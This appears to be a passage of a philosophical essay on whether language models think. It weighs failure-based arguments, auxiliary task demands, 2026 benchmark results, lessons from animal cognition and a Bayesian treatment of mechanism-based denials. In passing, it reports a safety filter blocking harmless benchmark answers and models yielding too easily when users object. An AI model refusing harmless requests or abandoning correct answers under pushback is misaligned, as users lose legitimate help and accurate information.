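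Millière and Rathkopf's warning against reading human concepts into circuits applies even where a label predicts well. After Claude read the single word "shark", its J-space contained patterns for "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". Several concepts may have been active, or only one that no English word fits. The J-lens can't distinguish these possibilities because it describes patterns only in tokens, so whatever it finds will look like a human concept. An idea that takes two tokens shows up in pieces, and one that people have never named may not show up at all. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in Claude's activity. Much of the rest seems to be bookkeeping, such as tracking grammar, but if Claude also has ways of solving problems that people lack, the J-lens would be poorly suited to finding them.

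## What must be shown before a capability is denied

Nobody has established which mechanism a thinker must have, and researchers who look for one inside a language model may miss it. One might naturally conclude that critics should not deny that a system thinks until someone has identified a mechanism common to everything that thinks.

Thermostats suggest this rule is too strict. A simple thermostat has a metal strip that bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. Hardly anyone believes it thinks, and we didn't need a settled theory of thinking to decide this. People could likewise tell that a wooden spoon wasn't gold long before chemists knew what gold was.

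A defender of the rule may reply that the thermostat is an easy case, because every serious account of thinking excludes it. It has no sentence-like states for a rule to apply to, and no flexible sense of which situations are alike. This reply is nearly right, but some accounts of belief are more permissive. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and Grzankowski and colleagues point out that very loose accounts of belief may admit chess computers. Still, McCarthy's thermostat would only have beliefs like "the room is too cold", and it would never reason from one belief to another.

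But this reply gives up the original rule. If agreement among the accounts is enough to deny thought to a thermostat, nobody has to identify a common mechanism first. Language models are a harder case because the accounts disagree about them, so a critic needs evidence about the models themselves. Some such evidence doesn't depend on a theory of thinking. Similarly, an ancient jeweller who knew nothing about atoms could test whether a yellow lump was pyrite by comparing its weight with that of a piece of gold the same size, since gold is nearly four times as dense.

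### Denial from failure

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed if he couldn't see anyone who knew the answer. The horse was watching for slight changes in people's posture and stopped tapping when he saw them. Pfungst didn't need to know how people add to show that Hans wasn't adding.

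Critics of language models often argue in a similar way. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor will start to wonder whether the student cheated, or memorised questions that the tutor had reused. The general argument runs roughly as follows:

- F1: If a model has a capability, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capability is enough.
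- F2: The model fails at some task of this type.
- Conclusion: We should be less confident that the model has the capability, because the capability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

This argument has no premise about mechanism, so it is much easier to defend than P2. It also has a weaker conclusion, that we should lower our confidence by an amount that depends on how else we could explain the failure.

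In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman used failures of this kind to argue that language models probably can't keep track of what people believe. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 could handle stories like this but often failed after Ullman made a small change, such as making the bag transparent. Keller and Eisenmann describe a later study by Pi and colleagues, who found that many of these errors disappeared when the story spelled out what the change implied, for instance that the person could see the popcorn. The model may therefore have been able to represent beliefs but not have grasped that people can see through a transparent bag, which is a different weakness from the one Ullman inferred.

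Keller and Eisenmann object more generally to treating a mental capability as something a system either has at the human level or lacks. People vary in how well they understand what others believe. F1 is too demanding if it requires success on *every* type of task, because no person would pass. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah's Ark. Some language models made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because he is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother, and these models gave it even when the mother died in the riddle's first sentence. They seem to have answered the familiar question instead of the one they were asked, as people do with Moses.

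Cappelen and Dever suggest that some mistakes are stronger evidence against a capability than others. If someone adds 3,477 and 2,508 and gets 5,975, we assume they slipped. If they add 1 and 1 and get 3, we begin to doubt that they can add. So the most damaging failures are those on easy tasks in ordinary conditions. But tasks and conditions that are easy for us may not be easy for a model. Models used to be notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". A model receives the word as tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as ten letters, and has to work out the spelling from what it has learned about them. People make predictable mistakes too. We see the inside of a hollow mask as a face sticking out towards us, because nearly all the faces we meet do stick out, but nobody concludes from this that we can't see.

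Subbarao Kambhampati has compared language models to Clever Hans. In reply, Cappelen and Dever imagine a Clever Mathematician who proves theorems by watching other mathematicians' faces and pursuing a line of argument when their eyes light up. They say that someone who could do this for any theorem would simply be a mathematician. This is hard to accept if the audience already knows the proofs, since much of each proof would then come from the audience. Pfungst's test is a better guide, and an equivalent for language models is to give them a problem that nobody has solved. An OpenAI model passed such a test with the unit distance problem.

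### Failing despite competence

Millière and Rathkopf use "auxiliary oversight" to mean the assumption that a model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the competence the test was meant to measure. They distinguish three causes of failure other than a lack of competence.

A test of one ability may also demand others. In Hu and Frank's study of grammar, for example, the prompt required a model to compare two sentences and reply with "1" or "2". Millière and Rathkopf count such a demand as auxiliary only if it makes performance worse and is separate from the competence that the researchers want to measure.

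Comparing models with people is unfair if only one side faces extra demands. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences with clauses inside other clauses, such as "The keys that the man by the doors is holding are old", where "are" has to agree with the distant "keys". People did better on the hardest sentences, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as people, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had attempted. The examples may have taught the models grammar as well as the task, but the people's training may have done the same for them, so the original comparison was not a good reason to think that models were worse at grammar.

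A model may also fail because it has too little computation. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat an internal stage of processing as often as the researchers choose before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions the model ranked "jars" higher, and after more it ranked "glow sticks" higher. The network and the question were the same each time, so the first answer did not show that the model couldn't solve the problem.

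The third cause is interference between processes inside the model. The small network that learned to add by rotation had memorised many sums before it found the general method. For a while it had both, and the memorised answers kept spoiling its performance on new sums. A test during that period would have missed a competence the network already had.

Blaming auxiliary causes could become a way to excuse any failure. A defender who blames one should therefore do what Lampinen did, and remove the supposed obstacle to see whether performance recovers. The defender must also show that the obstacle is separate from the competence, which is not always easy, as a dispute over letter puzzles shows. In one such puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, so MNO should change to MNQ. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or surpassed the average person on these puzzles. Martha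 Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models' performance dropped. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet makes the solver count positions, which models did badly without a computer program to help them.

Millière and Rathkopf think this may explain the drop. People also have to keep track of positions, they say, but have less trouble doing so, especially when they can look back at the shuffled alphabet. But moving two places along is part of this analogy, so counting is less clearly an extra demand here than answering "1" or "2" was in the grammar test. If models succeed when a program counts for them, they can find the relation but need help applying it. That would be a more useful conclusion than simply saying whether they can reason by analogy.

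### Two tests from 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games with no instructions. Players have to discover how each game works and what its goal is, and people can solve all of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, stresses that it needed a special setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to figures from the test's makers that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

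The setups differ in what the model retains as it plays. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains this for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can reuse its earlier work. When the testers reduced the model's reasoning effort from the maximum to medium, its score fell to 38.6% with the standard harness but stayed at or above 98% with the adapted one.

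Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the setup too much credit. The adapted harness, as ARC Prize describes it, preserves the model's own work and does not supply the rules of the games. A person who forgot everything after each move except what they had jotted down would play worse than usual, but we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't work out the rules. People who try the games keep their memories, so by Lampinen's standard the adapted setup is the fairer one for comparing models with people. It would still be wrong to credit the network alone with a score of 100%. The lower score is some evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is bad at choosing what to write down, but poor evidence that it can't learn an unfamiliar game.

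Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that the earlier model built symbolic descriptions of the games, which he had long argued AI systems should do. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is. That is a reasonable question, and we can answer it without identifying M.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure robustness. The exam has 136 groups of questions, each with four versions of one simple task, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then asked how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The average for the same five models fell to 86%.

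This fall is easy to overinterpret. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail at simple tasks in general. People would also find the stricter standard hard to meet. The human testers were right 90.8% of the time on the original version of each task, even after the researchers had removed tasks that fewer than three in four of them could do. If someone with that accuracy made mistakes at random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about one time in five. People's mistakes probably aren't random, and the testers didn't have to try 16 times, but we don't require this much consistency before agreeing that someone can count.

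The pattern of failures is more informative than the total. If a model lacked the capability that a group of questions tests, it should tend to fail several versions in that group. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered all four versions correctly in 80.5% of the groups. The figure would have been 77.4% if its failures on the four versions had been unrelated, so failing one version only weakly predicted failing another. In most of the groups where a leading model made a mistake, it failed only one version.

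This is good evidence against a general inability to do the tasks, but it doesn't mean that the failures were just bad luck. Different models often failed the same version. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed one version, though failures on the other three were rare. Something about that version's picture or wording was hard for nearly all of them, and they may have lacked some ability much narrower than spatial reasoning.

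About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture rather than from faulty reasoning. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its score under the strict standard fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. A tester who had used only the lower setting would have badly underestimated the model's ability with numbers and symbols, which fits Millière and Rathkopf's point about computation. Some models also lost marks because a safety filter blocked a harmless answer. Of the tasks the researchers first considered, people did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

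### Lessons from research on animals

Psychologists who study animals have argued about such questions for more than a century. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. The rule gives the right answer for Clever Hans. Applied to language models, it would mean explaining an answer by retrieval rather than reasoning whenever either could account for it.

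But the canon guards against only one kind of mistake. If an animal has the higher ability and our test can't distinguish it from the lower one, the canon leads us to wrongly deny the higher ability. It is also unclear what counts as "lower" in a machine. A retrieval process flexible enough to solve new puzzles might be no simpler than one that applies a rule. Millière and Rathkopf quote a better suggestion from the philosopher Elliott Sober, that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". Researchers should look for a test on which the two explanations predict different results, as Pfungst did.

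Animal research also provides examples of auxiliary causes. In the mirror test, researchers put a mark on an animal's body where it can see the mark only in a mirror. An animal that tries to remove the mark seems to recognise itself. One that ignores the mark may fail to recognise itself, or it may recognise itself but not care about the mark.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of defining mental abilities by how people exercise them while also exaggerating how well people do so. Anyone who denies that a model can reason because it falls for a trick question may be making this mistake, since many people fall for trick questions too. Ali Boyle proposes using human abilities as templates for a search, which helps with the problem of defining abilities by the human version because it doesn't require every thinker to match the template.

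The primatologist Frans de Waal made the opposite complaint to Morgan's. He accused scientists of "anthropodenial", the refusal, whatever the evidence, to consider that animals might have humanlike minds. Gilestro extends this complaint to language models, but de Waal's argument is harder to apply to them. De Waal held that if two *related* species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is that they have similar motives. Language models lack the shared ancestry from which chimpanzees and humans inherited much of their psychology. Gilestro replies that we credit octopuses with intelligence although our lineages separated over 600 million years ago. This is true, but octopuses do not learn to open jars by studying an enormous record of people opening them. With a language model we have to rule out that kind of copying, and its evolutionary distance from us doesn't rule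 it out.

### Gilestro's charge of shifting criteria

Gilestro thinks many critics would not accept any evidence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had joked about this kind of resistance, saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. For decades people regarded the Turing test as the standard for machine intelligence, but after GPT-4.5 passed a version of it in a 2025 study, critics said it measured only conversational skill. Critics had called chess "mere calculation" after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, and they discounted Go and the bar exam in much the same way.

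Gilestro offers a checklist for spotting arguments of this kind. Its questions include what evidence would change the critic's mind, whether the critic would apply the same standard to people, and whether the critic has dropped a test because a machine passed it. One of his historical examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman whom eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned in 1772 because printers did not believe she had written her poems. The examiners confirmed that she had, but Thomas Jefferson still dismissed her work as imitation. Gilestro says that her case and that of language models are not morally comparable, and that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning. The cases also differ because Wheatley was a human being, which gave Jefferson overwhelming reason to expect the same abilities in her as in any other poet. Whether we have any such reason with language models is the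 question at issue.

The charge is fair against a person who proposes a test, sees a machine pass it and then rejects it without giving a reason. It is much less fair against critics as a group, because the people who rejected the Turing test were often not the ones who had proposed it. Ned Block published his objection in 1981, when no machine was close to passing. People can also have good reasons to change their minds about a test. Chess programmers found that a machine could win by searching enormous numbers of positions, which showed that chess required less general intelligence than many had assumed. ARC Prize openly replaces its tests as models improve, to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people.

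Gilestro also criticises people who object to how a model works rather than what it does. But he concedes that the objection "has genuine force", since someone who guesses the right answer hasn't shown competence. Under his checklist, such an objection fails only if the critic doesn't explain why the mechanism is incompatible with the capability. Block's argument passes because he explained what was wrong with a lookup table.

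Gilestro calls rivals of functionalism unscientific because no evidence could refute them. P2 is indeed hard to refute by experiment, since it is a claim about what thinking is. But Gilestro's own definition of intelligence as flexible success in a wide range of environments is also hard to refute that way. We have to judge the two claims by argument and by how well they fit clear cases. Critics and defenders can still predict, before a test, how a model without the capability would perform. It would be reasonable to ask both sides which results would change their minds.

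### Attribution by default

Grzankowski and colleagues reverse the usual starting point, holding that we should credit something with a mind if it converses coherently, knows a great deal and seems to reason, unless we find a reason not to. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined discovering that a lifelong pen-pal was a machine. Harnad thought that, after years of being sure the pen-pal had a mind, it would be arbitrary to change our view only because of what it was made of.

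The discovery ought still to make some difference, since our confidence rested partly on the assumption that a person wrote the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues can accept this, because they think attributions of mental states can be overturned by further evidence. They mention ELIZA, the program that imitated a psychiatrist, as a case in which a closer look would change our initial impression.

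They also use ordinary speech as evidence about what our concepts cover. Botanists decided that kelp is not a plant, but still looked for a group that included most of what people called plants. Similarly, if many people readily say that a language model believes something, this is some evidence that "belief" names a broad kind that includes states of the model. The evidence is weak, because people say such things for convenience and others firmly refuse to say them.

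Grzankowski and colleagues argue that even if this undemanding account of belief is wrong, it might still describe something real. They take from Jerry Fodor the idea that a belief is an internal state with a content and the right causes and effects, and they call any state that meets these conditions an "F-belief". Human belief may involve more, but a model with F-beliefs would have a simple kind of mental state. This proposal is sensible because researchers can look for F-beliefs without first settling what human belief is. But F-beliefs alone would not show that a model thinks. Grzankowski and colleagues list "rational deliberation" with consciousness among the states that may demand much more, and they advise more caution about those. Their default is therefore strongest for belief and desire and weaker for reasoning.

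A default also raises the question of who has the burden of proof. Grzankowski and colleagues put it on critics who say that a model's history or lack of a body rules thought out, while Polger and Shapiro put it on those who believe that minds can be built in different ways. Courts need a fixed rule because they have to reach a verdict, and because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Inquiry into language models can do without one. Each claim needs support in proportion to its strength:

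- "Nobody has shown that this model can plan" requires only that the existing evidence be poor.
- "This model can't plan" requires failures that auxiliary causes do not explain, or evidence that it uses a process incapable of planning.
- "No language model could think" requires something like P2.

Critics sometimes establish only that nobody has shown a model to have a capability, and then assert that the capability is impossible for it. Defenders make the corresponding mistake if they refute the claim of impossibility and conclude that the model thinks.

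### Replies to an alleged lack

Many critics argue that a model can't have some capability because it lacks a feature that the capability requires. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, for example, argue that language models cannot assert anything. On their view, a speaker can make assertions only if others can punish it for breaking the rules of assertion, and a language model can't be punished because nothing is bad for it. Cappelen and Dever give three replies to such arguments, and all three apply to P2 and P3.

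One reply is that the capability doesn't require the feature. The best way to show this is to find someone who has the capability without the feature, and people vary so much that there is often an example. If a critic proposes that thinking requires a constant inner voice or an intact language network, we can point to people who think without one. But this reply doesn't work for neurons, which every known thinker has.

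Another reply is that the model has the feature in an unfamiliar form. If thinking requires perception, Cappelen and Dever suggest, a model might perceive the text it receives, or even perceive the world indirectly through what people have written about it. The second suggestion uses the word very loosely, since a person who has only read about Bergen hasn't perceived it, even if a causal chain links the city to the page. The reply is more convincing when a critic has described the feature by its function. For example, a critic might describe M as a limited store of information that many processes can use, and experiments on Claude have found something similar.

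The boldest reply is that if reasoning requires M and a model plainly reasons, the model must have M. Suppose we have a signed confession from Smith that he shot Jones, and somebody objects that Smith doesn't own a gun. If the only evidence for the objection is that most people in the area don't own one, we should conclude that Smith does. Cappelen and Dever admit that this reasoning works only when the evidence for the capability is stronger than the evidence that the feature is missing. If the only evidence against Smith was a debt, and the police had searched his house and the local gun shops' records and found nothing, we should begin to think him innocent.

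How well the reply works therefore depends on whether anyone can check for M. If M is neurons, a model's success at proving theorems is no reason to infer that it has them, because we already know that it doesn't. If M is a rule that responds to the structure of thoughts, researchers have searched only a small part of any model for it, and success on a wide range of unfamiliar puzzles is evidence that the rule exists. The critic can still object that saying the model "plainly reasons" assumes we have already decided what reasoning is. A defender can avoid this dispute by describing what the model did in neutral terms and then asking how likely it would be to do that without M.

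### Suspending judgement

If nobody knows what thinking is, perhaps we should neither deny it to language models nor attribute it to them. Keller and Eisenmann come close to this view. They note that understanding has no agreed definition, and they describe a framework by Huili Chen and colleagues that allows for different accounts of it. A machine could understand according to one account, because of what it can do, but not according to another, because of how it represents the world. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that it is premature to dismiss the possibility that language models understand.

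By the same reasoning, it is premature to be confident that language models understand. Cappelen and Dever's conclusion that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent depends on a view about what makes something a cognitive agent, or at least about what counts as evidence of one. If such views are unsettled, the conclusion is less secure. Even if we suspend judgement about whether a model thinks, we can know that it solves puzzles with invented words and gives way too easily when a user objects.

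It would also be a mistake to suppose that an unsettled question makes evidence worthless. A simple calculation shows how someone who is unsure about P2 should respond to learning that a system lacks M. Suppose that, before we learn this, we give the system a 0.5 chance of thinking. Suppose also that if it doesn't think, there is a 0.95 chance that it lacks M. Let x be the chance that it would lack M if it does think. Bayes' theorem then gives:

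P(thinks | lacks M) = 0.5x / (0.5x + 0.5 × 0.95) = x / (x + 0.95)

The value of x depends on how important M is to thinking:

| View of M | x | Chance that the system thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly necessary for thinking | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Optional | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| Either view, with equal confidence in each | 0.425 | 0.31 |

Learning that the system lacks M should almost persuade us that it doesn't think if M is nearly necessary, but should hardly change our view if M is optional. Someone who finds the two views equally plausible should use the average of the two values of x, which is 0.425. With that value, the discovery lowers the probability that the system thinks from 0.5 to 0.31. Uncertainty about P2 therefore weakens the argument from different mechanisms but still leaves it some force.

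These numbers are invented. The calculation assumes we are certain that the system lacks M. We can be certain of this for neurons, but not for most other candidates. It also assumes that the starting chance of 0.5 and the figure of 0.95 are the same whichever view of M is right. The least secure number is 0.8, because nobody knows what proportion of possible thinkers lack M, since all the thinkers we know about are animals. The result also depends on our confidence in the two views. Someone 90% confident that M is nearly necessary should end up with a chance of about 0.12, and someone only 10% confident should end up with about 0.43.

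P2 as critics usually state it is stricter than the first view in the table. It implies that nothing without M could think, so x is 0. Someone who is certain of this will give the system no chance of thinking, and no later success can raise that chance, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. But someone who thinks strict P2 and the view that M is optional are equally likely should use an x of 0.4, which gives about 0.30. The argument can make a person certain that language models don't think only if they are already certain of P2.

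Now suppose that the system passes a test, and that it is ten times as likely to pass if it thinks as if it doesn't, whether or not M is necessary. The 0.31 chance that it thinks rises to 0.82, while the 0.05 chance rises only to 0.34. A critic may say that ten is too generous, given how developers train these systems. That objection is more plausible for a familiar exam question than for a new puzzle with invented words.
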